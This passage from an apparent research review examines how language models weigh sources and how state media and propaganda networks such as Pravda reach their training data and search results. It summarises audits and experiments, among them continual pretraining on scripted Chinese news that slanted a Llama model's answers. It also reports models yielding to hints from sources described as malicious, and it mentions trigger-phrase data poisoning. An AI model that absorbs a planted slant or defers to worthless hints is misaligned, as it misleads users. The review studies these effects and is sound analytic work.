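### Hints that carry no information

Models can also move towards an answer that comes with no evidence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a remark that the user's dog favours a particular option. They tested three small reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families and sampled 200 to 500 answers per question for each type of hint. A professor's hint had the most influence, but a friend's had almost the same effect as a dog's.

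To find out how much influence a hint should have, they described its source to the Qwen and Gemma models as a predictor with a stated accuracy r. Under the rule for weighting sources by reliability, a hint about a question with four options should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

log(3r / (1 − r))

Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance, or zero. The log-odds of the suggested answer, defined as log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, should have stayed the same at 25% and fallen below that. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds, but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

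When the prompt described the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the log-odds of the hinted answer still rose by about 0.44. That would raise an answer's probability from 25% to 34%, compared with at least 71% for the dog's hint. Warnings not to trust a retrieved passage also weakened its hint without cancelling it. The models moved away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative information when the prompt stated it outright.

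Guo and colleagues offer a possible cause. They rewarded a toy network for following hints, whether or not the hints were informative, and it learned to follow the useless ones too. Raters who prefer agreeable answers might have a similar effect on chatbots. The language models in the study have only about 2 to 3 billion parameters, so the numbers may not apply to frontier systems.

### Newer models with a track record in front of them

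Newer models differ widely in how they use information about sources. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed. In the prompt, one source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

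| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All six models could almost always identify the better source, but Qwen3.8 never acted on this and GPT-6 Sol always did. A source that is right only half the time deserves no weight, so an ideal judge with no other evidence would always side with the better source, as GPT-6 Sol did. The researchers did not define a correct answer for these cases.

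GPT-5.4 relied on a different cue, which was whether agreeing reports came from separate observations or from one shared record. This shifted its choices by 70.2 points. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 0.7 points in the same design, but by 42.3 points in another. A model can therefore use track records very well but be less consistent at discounting copied reports.

Changing the prompt closed part of the gap in some models. Restating the relevant facts in prose raised the effect of the swap in Qwen3.5 27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points, and a prompt with an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. The same changes had almost no effect on the 9B model. Nearly all the larger models were at least 96% accurate when a trusted record settled the dispute.

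This benchmark gives the model a source's track record, so it tests only whether the model uses that information. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score therefore doesn't show whether it would trust the right newspapers. Learn2Discern also tests whether a model knows which real outlets are reliable.

A track record should also count for more on some subjects than on others. In Guan (2026), *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, six models read a log in which one villager had forecast the river's level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. All six trusted the better forecaster more about the river. Five also trusted him more when he gave natural explanations for other events, such as that a fever came from goat pens, but hardly more when his explanations involved spirits. Some limit like this is sensible, but a benchmark that gives each outlet a single reliability score can't reward it.

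### Fact-checking by current models

In most fact-checking tests, a model gives a verdict on a claim without a prior answer or a competing source. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that journalists at PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Standard models had average F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Reasoning helped little, and web search helped only moderately even though PolitiFact's own articles were online.

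When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best score rose to 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that found the right summary only had to copy the rating. PolitiFact's rating scale, though, makes the models look worse than they are, because the difference between "True" and "Mostly True" depends partly on editorial judgment. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate with only two labels.

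These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the evidence on newer ones is scattered. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3 32B rejected most of ten recent false claims. Only 10% to 19% of their lines of reasoning matched those of human fact-checkers, but the study judged most of the rest relevant and sufficient. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored close to 0.9 out of 1 at classifying cancer misinformation on Reddit, about the same as the much older GPT-4o.

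Claims from ordinary users seem to be harder. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking platform Lenz, tested five frontier models on about 1,000 claims from the platform's users. The models disagreed about the verdict on 63% of the claims, though many of the disagreements may have been mild because the scale had five points. They agreed far more often on claims where all five were confident. A developer could use this to decide which claims need a human check, but models that agree may share a misconception.

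Models judge claims much more easily when the prompt contains good evidence. In *SciTrue* (2026), frontier models reached a pair accuracy of about 93% when checking scientific claims against tables and figures, partly by exploiting the fact that the claims came in pairs. Even when given the source, models add things it doesn't support. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies added unsupported content in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did so in 5.6%, so newer models don't always do better.

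### Where reasoning and search help

Reasoning helps most when the model already has something to compare a claim with. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when the prompt contained misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer.

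Accuracy fell less on facts when the model had also learned related ones. In one of the later tests, which simulated peer pressure, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the best-connected facts and 28.8% for the most isolated ones. The drops were smaller in a version of the model that reasons before answering, at 11.3% and 22.6%, but its drop on the most isolated facts was still larger than the drop on the best-connected facts without reasoning.

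Reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984. The model needs an outside source, and search provides one only if somebody has published the answer and the model finds the right page. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a newsletter's account of a study of models with web search, 38.8% of errors came from failed retrieval and 32.7% from pages that were on topic but didn't answer the question. When the questions contained false premises, Grok 4 was right 70% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%, barely better than guessing among six options. Audits of public chatbots with search also vary. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports mostly good results, while Full Fact (2026) found misinformation from several models.

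Many claims about obscure subjects can't be checked against published sources. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) compared 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by language models with Wikipedia and other web pages. The share it could confirm fell from 94% to 56% as the subjects became more obscure, while the share it could show to be false stayed below 2%. The available pages neither confirmed nor refuted the rest, which made up more than 40% of claims about the most obscure subjects. A curator that kept these claims would let some errors through, but deleting them would probably discard a lot of rare but accurate knowledge.

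## State media in training corpora and its effect on models

A government that controls the press can publish one account of an event in hundreds of outlets and remove the pages that contradict it. Training data from that country's web then contains little evidence against the official account, at least in the local language. Researchers have traced state media text from the web into public training corpora and found signs of it in commercial chatbots' answers.

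The most detailed evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The paper consists of six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 countries.

### Official wording in a public corpus

The first study measured how much text on the Chinese web overlaps with two collections of what the researchers call state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

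They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they counted the five-word sequences in each and computed the cosine similarity of the counts, which is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they have the same sequences in the same proportions. They treated pairs scoring 0.2 or above as matches. Two documents with 400 different sequences each would reach this threshold by sharing 80. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved copying, either between the two documents or from a common source.

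About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% and was highest for meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The paper compares the total with Chinese Wikipedia and gets a ratio of about 41 to 1. But the total includes matching text on any website, while the Wikipedia figure includes only pages from Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found it in 0.13% of documents, which reduces the ratio to about 12 to 1.

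Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

A match shows that a page shares wording with an official text, but does not prove that the page is propaganda. Most matching pages repeat only parts of an official text, and many combine unrelated material. Standard official phrases can also spread without anybody copying a particular article. But the two collections cover only some of the ways in which the Chinese state shapes the media, so the share of state-influenced text is probably higher than the match rate. The match rate was higher when the researchers used articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of state television news.

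### What commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the original ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if they could turn the model's continuation into the original ending by changing fewer than 40% of the characters.

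The five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as they completed the ordinary phrases.

Because official language is formulaic, the researchers checked whether the models could have guessed the endings. In a sample of CulturaX, only 6% of the state phrases had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess. In a stricter test with random three-sentence passages from 6,499 widely reprinted articles, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 26 passages and GPT-4o reproduced nine.

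This is good evidence that the models were trained on official Chinese text, but it doesn't show how much of that text was in their training data or whether it changed their opinions. The experiments with random source tags showed that a model can memorise a text without internalising its claims.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested the effect directly. The researchers gave three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, continual pretraining on different Chinese texts:

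- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary CulturaX pages of similar length, without the state-coordinated text

Each copy received up to 64,000 training examples, followed by brief instruction training in English. The researchers then asked 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a copy that had received only the instruction training.

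All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. These examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, similar to the amount that implanted single false facts in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. After 64,000 examples, the copies answered "Is China an autocracy?" as follows:

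| Added training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" |

The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, but not by how much. When GPT-4o instead rated each answer on its own, scripted news again had the largest effect.

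The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean. Both languages share some written characters with Chinese and so share tokens in the model. English answers shifted less than Chinese ones.

The results held in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, but weakened when the researchers translated the instruction-training data into Chinese. Post-training in the affected language can apparently undo some of the slant, even when that training doesn't target politics.

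This experiment shows that training on official text can cause a favourable slant, because the copies differed only in their training text. It can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. The Llama copies were trained on the official text last, which probably exaggerates its influence, as in most experiments that add text after pretraining.

### The same question in Chinese and English

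If official text affects commercial models in the same way, those models should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that both were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know each answer's original language, chose the more favourable one. For questions about China, they chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

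When language models judged answers to a larger set of questions, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The figure was higher for each company's larger model. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in a large public collection of ChatGPT logs began with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of the requests they examined were for help writing a text, such as a school essay.

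These audits show that the difference exists, but it could have several causes. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, without any direction from the state. Developers may also have done less post-training in Chinese.

The Llama experiment makes official text a more plausible cause. Changing only the training text produced the same pattern, a favourable shift that was largest in Chinese. Scripted articles also had a larger effect than unscripted ones on similar topics, so language and subject matter don't explain the whole effect. But ordinary Chinese web pages shifted the answers too, and such pages may account for some of the gap in commercial models. Censorship also affects what people publish on those pages, so even this comparison doesn't fully separate public opinion from state control.

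Political caution in models can also have causes other than state media. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten commercial models refused 34% of requests to write political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries. In nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, Gemini 3 Pro cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. A model can learn about those laws from accurate reporting. Neither these tests nor the *Nature* studies show that the Chinese government set out to manipulate the models.

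### The comparison of 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Finland, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. A language like Spanish wouldn't work, because no single government controls most of what people publish in it. The researchers asked about each country's leaders, institutions and political system in English and in the national language, with about 134 questions per country. They then compared the answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

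Answers about countries with less press freedom tended to be more favourable in the national language than in English. For the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern held for most models when Spanish or Chinese replaced English. It mostly disappeared when questions in the national languages were about the United States, so a more positive tone in some languages can't explain it.

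Still, this is a correlation. Only six of the countries were in the lowest category of press freedom, including Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, whose languages probably have little text online. A model trained on little text in a language might give blander answers in it, which a judge could rate as favourable. The China studies give reason to think state control contributes to the pattern, but nobody has repeated the training experiment with Turkmen or Vietnamese news.

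### The check on newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers have since repeated three of the studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and published the results on a companion website. In *Model Audit*, all nine newer models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, because its English answers were already very favourable. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a very strong negative correlation (−0.89) between press freedom and favourable answers in the comparison across countries.

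Changes in method affect the details. The new audits leave out questions that a model refused to answer. *Cross-National Audit* reports refusal rates from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the models didn't all answer the same questions.

Messing also reports that newer models have memorised far more state-media phrases. Some of this increase may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the new procedure counts a match if the expected ending appears anywhere in a model's reply, and the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. Longer replies allow more chances for a match. The newer models were also instructed to continue the text directly. The finding that models complete state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones is more reliable, because both kinds of phrase were tested in the same way.

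*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) independently tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and found a similar result. Fifteen took different positions in Chinese and English, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini got perfect scores in both. Ten questions are too few to show that these two models are free of the slant, and the larger GPT-4o had a wide gap in the *Nature* audit. A developer could also remove the difference between languages, for instance through extensive fine-tuning, but as Waight and colleagues point out, this would not remove the influence. A model that gave the same slanted answer in every language would pass any test that only compares languages.

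### A favourable answer can be true

None of the six studies measured accuracy. The judges decided which answer was more favourable, and the less favourable one wasn't always more truthful. English-language sources have their own slant, so a Chinese answer could sometimes be fairer than an English one.

Much state-coordinated text is accurate. The passages the commercial models reproduced include a report that China's central bank had cut its lending rate to 5.1% in 2015, an account of a cargo spacecraft's launch, and Xi Jinping's condolences to Lebanon after the Beirut explosion. Learning these passages does not harm a model and may make its answers better informed.

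But a text can mislead without containing a false sentence. A news archive that reports every successful launch in the space programme but none of its corruption would mislead a model about the programme. Other answers in the Llama experiment were plainly misleading. Asked about local elections in China, the copy trained on scripted news described them as fair and just, with strict oversight. The copy trained on ordinary web pages instead of scripted news made the worst factual error in this example. It also called the elections fair, and it added that China has a multi-party electoral system, although one party holds power.

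The same process can spread useful information. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health communication also influences models' output in a country's language. A filter that removed all text from powerful institutions would also remove this public health information.

### Why a quality filter keeps official text

Professional journalists write state media and editors check its grammar, so it has most of the features that quality filters select for. Classifier scores mostly track style, so a scripted article should score about as well as an independent one. Waight and colleagues found their 3.1 million matches in CulturaX after it had been cleaned and deduplicated. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from the FineWeb corpora, which had also been filtered.

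Removing duplicates only partly helps. Some of the scripts appeared as identical text in at least 30 newspapers on a single day, and software can easily find such copies. A company's web page that contains two official paragraphs among other material is harder to detect, because most of the page is different.

Repetition in state media also makes methods that look for agreement between sources unreliable, because thirty newspapers that print the same script count as thirty independent sources. Their account is coherent, and censorship removes the pages that would contradict it.

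A developer can filter by source instead. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded websites that were on lists of known disinformation sources or under EU sanctions. The developers also filtered their Russian data by topic. A blocklist works even when the writing is excellent. But only 12% of the matching pages in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, so a list of such sites would have missed most of the official wording. It would also have removed the reports about interest rates and rocket launches.

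Contradictions missing from text in one language often exist in other languages. A model trained on English text about Chinese politics has evidence that could lead it to discount the official account in Chinese. The gap between its answers in the two languages suggests that it doesn't fully use this evidence.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

China's newspapers are written for human readers, and their effect on models may be unintended. But researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) consider it almost certain that the operators of the Pravda network want to influence language models. The network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to publish enormous numbers of articles. Chatbots have repeated its claims after finding its pages through web search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, examined whether the network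 could also reach models through their training data.

It found about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. This is still a small share, since a single monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, and 40,000 would be 0.002% of it.

The researchers looked for signs of learning by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the opening of an article and checking whether it could produce the rest. They did the same with material from other Russian and Chinese operations.

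| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, because most pages are newer than the model's training data |
| Article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
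| Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | Not reproduced |

There is no direct evidence yet that any model has learned from the Pravda network's pages during training. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of those pages existed.

The RT article shows that known propaganda can pass a large developer's filters and be memorised by a model almost word for word. But the researchers prompted the model with the article's opening, which makes it likely to continue in the same voice. They didn't test whether it would repeat the claim in answer to a neutral question.

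The negative results are also hard to interpret. Meta may have filtered out Reliable Russian News, or Llama may have trained on it without memorising it. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training data, and Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters. The result for Glassbridge was negative because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive stores them empty. Press releases on the same sites don't need the script, and Llama reproduced one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary almost word for word.

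DFRLab cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but that finding concerned a trigger phrase, not a belief, so it doesn't show that 40,000 Pravda pages would change a model's beliefs. There is a vast amount of reporting on the war in Ukraine, and most of it would contradict those pages. They are more likely to matter for claims that nobody else has written about, or in languages with less text, where DFRLab also expects a larger effect.

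### Counting by website name

The measured size of such a network in a corpus depends heavily on how it is counted. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains and reported almost two million documents from Pravda-related sites in 2024 alone, although he excluded English documents.

This figure is probably far too high as a measure of propaganda. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and ordinary news outlets use the name, including one of Ukraine's best-known news sites and a Slovak daily. Ukrainian and Slovak together made up two thirds of his documents. His count also begins in 2013, but DFRLab dates the growth of the network's English site from 2023. After comparing the texts with typical propaganda themes, he classified only about 2.68% as hardcore propaganda.

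The same problem affects his most striking result. In Nemotron, a training dataset from Nvidia, he found 30 Pravda-related documents per million in the high-quality part and two per million in the low-quality part. If most of these documents are propaganda, the quality filter favours it, but if most come from ordinary newspapers, the filter has only ranked professional journalism above junk. Somebody would have to read a sample to find out which.

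## Audits of public chatbots and reported incidents

Auditors ask public chatbots questions and check the responses. This shows what answers people get, which counting propaganda in a corpus can't show. But auditors usually can't inspect the training data or see everything the search tool fetched.

### Why an audit rarely reveals where a falsehood came from

Suppose a chatbot with web search answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may have learned the mistake in pretraining, repeated it from a travel article that its search tool fetched, misread a correct page, or guessed. The user sees the same answer in every case, but the remedies differ. Cleaner training data would do little for a chatbot that repeats errors from the pages it retrieves.

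Citations don't reliably show where a claim came from. Huo, writing for the US broadcaster NPR, cites research on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which found that about one in nine factual claims were not supported by the cited sources. A false claim with a link beside it may therefore come from the model's parameters or from a page that the answer doesn't list.

Dates are more useful for tracing the source of an error. A model can't have learned a story in pretraining if the story first appeared after its training data ended, so a falsehood that is only days old almost certainly came from retrieval or a guess. Other errors point to the training data. In 2026, Grok told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, which a model might well say if its knowledge predated his time in office. Dates don't help with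 old myths, because those are both in the training data and on the live web.

An auditor could separate the two routes by asking the same model the same question with search on and with search off. But most audits aim to test the product as people use it, which is mostly with search on.

### Foreign propaganda in July 2026

NPR ran an audit with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions in English about each story. One was neutral, such as whether an event had happened, and the other assumed that it had and asked why. In mid-July NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, which all had internet access.

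NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and one that did only some was "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. Every chatbot rejected the premise. Meta AI did worse on a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the source was a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

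NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search engines by counting only complete failures to challenge a false story. A search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often by this measure, which is also lenient on search engines, since one good link is enough to pass and a user might never open it.

AI summaries above search results failed more often than the search engines did. Overall, the summaries still debunked most of the stories. Google's usually did, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than 15 of the 30 questions, so its result rests on a small sample.

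Huo also reports that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. Those sources may have misled Claude, but the same pattern would appear if only state media had covered a story, because Claude would have found few other pages to cite and little evidence to debunk it.

### Why Full Fact found so many errors

Full Fact published a much less favourable analysis in the same month. Since February, its reporters had been asking several models about the claims they were investigating, just before publishing their articles. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one case, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real.

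The two audits tested such different things that their results don't conflict.

| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 stories from foreign states and their allies | Claims circulating in Britain, mostly with images or video |
| Age of the claims | Up to about seven months | Often new, with Full Fact's own check still unpublished |
| Wording | Half neutral, half leading | Neutral |
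| Access | Public chatbots | Developer interface, including older Gemini models |
| Result | About three quarters debunked | 39 major errors, out of an unstated total |

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39 errors without a total. Question wording can't explain why Full Fact's results look worse than NPR's, because Full Fact's questions were neutral and half of NPR's assumed that the falsehood was true. The type of claim probably explains more, since recognising a fake photograph is a different skill from weighing written sources. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated image of a political rally, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images, so some models may not have seen the pictures. Such errors aren't evidence that a model learned misinformation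 in training or found it through search.

A claim's age also mattered in Full Fact's repeat tests. After Full Fact published its article on the Ryanair picture, every model that had got the picture wrong gave the right answer. Grok and one Gemini model also corrected other false claims and cited Full Fact's articles. Publishing an article doesn't change a model's parameters, so these corrections must have come largely through retrieval. But five of the listed errors persisted after publication. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, still called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, so a tendency to flag content as fake can also cause errors.

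Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. The first objection is fair for two of the three Gemini models, but the third was newer and also made mistakes. The retest is weaker evidence because by then Gemini could find fact-checks that didn't exist when Full Fact first asked.

### NewsGuard's figures from 2025

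Chatbots looked less reliable in earlier NewsGuard audits, and they appeared to be getting worse. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the share of answers containing false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later.

Much of that increase arose because the chatbots stopped refusing to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that they declined 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. If the remaining answers were debunks, their share also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than in the headline figures.

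NewsGuard asked about each of ten false claims in three ways. According to Euronews (2025), one prompt was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one was a malicious attempt to get around the chatbot's safeguards. A chatbot may write propaganda on request even if it can identify the content as false, so the third type partly measures compliance. NPR's test left out that type, so we can't treat the change from 35% false answers in 2025 to about a quarter unsuccessful ones in 2026 as progress.

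Thirty prompts per chatbot is also a small sample. The Decoder lists rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for a model from Inflection, or 3 and 17 answers out of 30. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between Copilot's 37% and ChatGPT's 40% is only one answer.

NewsGuard sells data to AI companies, and its *August 2025 Anniversary Progress Report* (2025) promotes its testing as the leading service of its kind. NewsGuard therefore has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need help with misinformation. This is a reason to look at how it chose the claims and prompts, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

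NewsGuard's monthly results also varied with the amount of breaking news. NewsGuard (2025) reported a failure rate of 40% in June 2025, counting refusals as failures, and attributed this to fast-moving events for which reliable reports were scarce or late. The rate fell in July. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests this was partly because of less breaking news, rather than because the chatbots had improved.

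### Manipulation or gaps in coverage

Many of the disputed answers cite Russian sites, and researchers disagree about why. In March 2025 NewsGuard argued that the Pravda network, whose pages have also turned up in Common Crawl, was flooding the web to influence chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles from the network in one year. Lawfare similarly argued that propaganda outlets imitate legitimate media and optimise their pages for search, often mainly to infect AI models.

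According to a 2025 response in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, a Harvard Kennedy School journal, chatbots cite Kremlin sites more because of gaps in coverage than because of manipulation. On this view, they cite such a site when a question is so narrow or new that reliable outlets have published little about it.

These explanations are compatible, because one concerns why the pages exist and the other concerns why a chatbot picks them. An operator who wants to influence chatbots would benefit from writing about subjects that nobody else covers. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If volume were enough, chatbots would repeat the network's stories even on subjects with plenty of good reporting. If gaps matter more, errors should occur mostly on obscure and recent claims, and become less common when somebody publishes a reliable account.

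Most of the audits fit the second prediction. NewsGuard's failure rate was high when reliable reports were scarce, and several models gave corrected answers once Full Fact had published. Huo describes a working paper in which Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. Search can sometimes fill a gap with a source in another language. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish page had debunked, and said that a chatbot found and used that page.

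The volume of false content may still matter when reliable pages exist. In July 2025 NewsGuard found that some chatbots gave hoax sites the same weight as authoritative fact-checks and seemed to treat repetition as a sign of reliability. Schuster and colleagues found the same weakness in controlled tests.

In late 2025, researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington, put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and told them to cite sources. The researchers found at least one state-aligned source in 57% of the answers (*AI-Amplified Narratives*, 2026).

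That figure depends heavily on counting Al Jazeera, which the models cited 52% of the time, as state-aligned. FDD does so because Qatar's government largely funds the outlet and the country's ruling family runs it. If that percentage and the total refer to the same set of answers, only about 5% of answers cited another state-aligned outlet without also citing Al Jazeera. Readers who regard Al Jazeera as a legitimate news organisation will find the total much less alarming. The models cited Russian outlets less often, though the Pravda network or the Russian news agency TASS appeared in the citations for 20% of neutral questions about the war in Ukraine.

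FDD also counted citations, and a citation to state media doesn't show that an answer was wrong. State media can report a casualty figure or a vote correctly, and a model can cite a claim to reject it. FDD notes that the answers were often more balanced than the articles they linked to, but worries that users who follow the links to check an answer will read something more extreme.

FDD attributes this to a different kind of gap, in which good reporting on these wars exists but chatbots often can't read it. Many Western newspapers charge for access or block AI companies' software, while state media are free. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching their pages to answer questions.

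But the choice of search tool also seems to matter. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited the Pravda network, although none of the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search came from it. NPR, by contrast, found that AI answers and search engines linked to state media at largely similar rates.

Chatbots cite much better sources when they can access the right pages. In the study of PolitiFact claims by DeVerna and colleagues, NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. This share of sources isn't directly comparable with FDD's 57%, which is the share of answers with at least one state-aligned source. Most of the PolitiFact claims were also old enough for journalists to have checked them.

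Deliberate attempts to fill gaps also come from outside Russia. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a fake American think tank, funded by Israel, that published about a hundred reports in nine days. *The Guardian* had described the site as an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The pace and the missing bylines are good evidence of intent, but they don't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

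### The r/poisonai campaign and the death of Donald Trump

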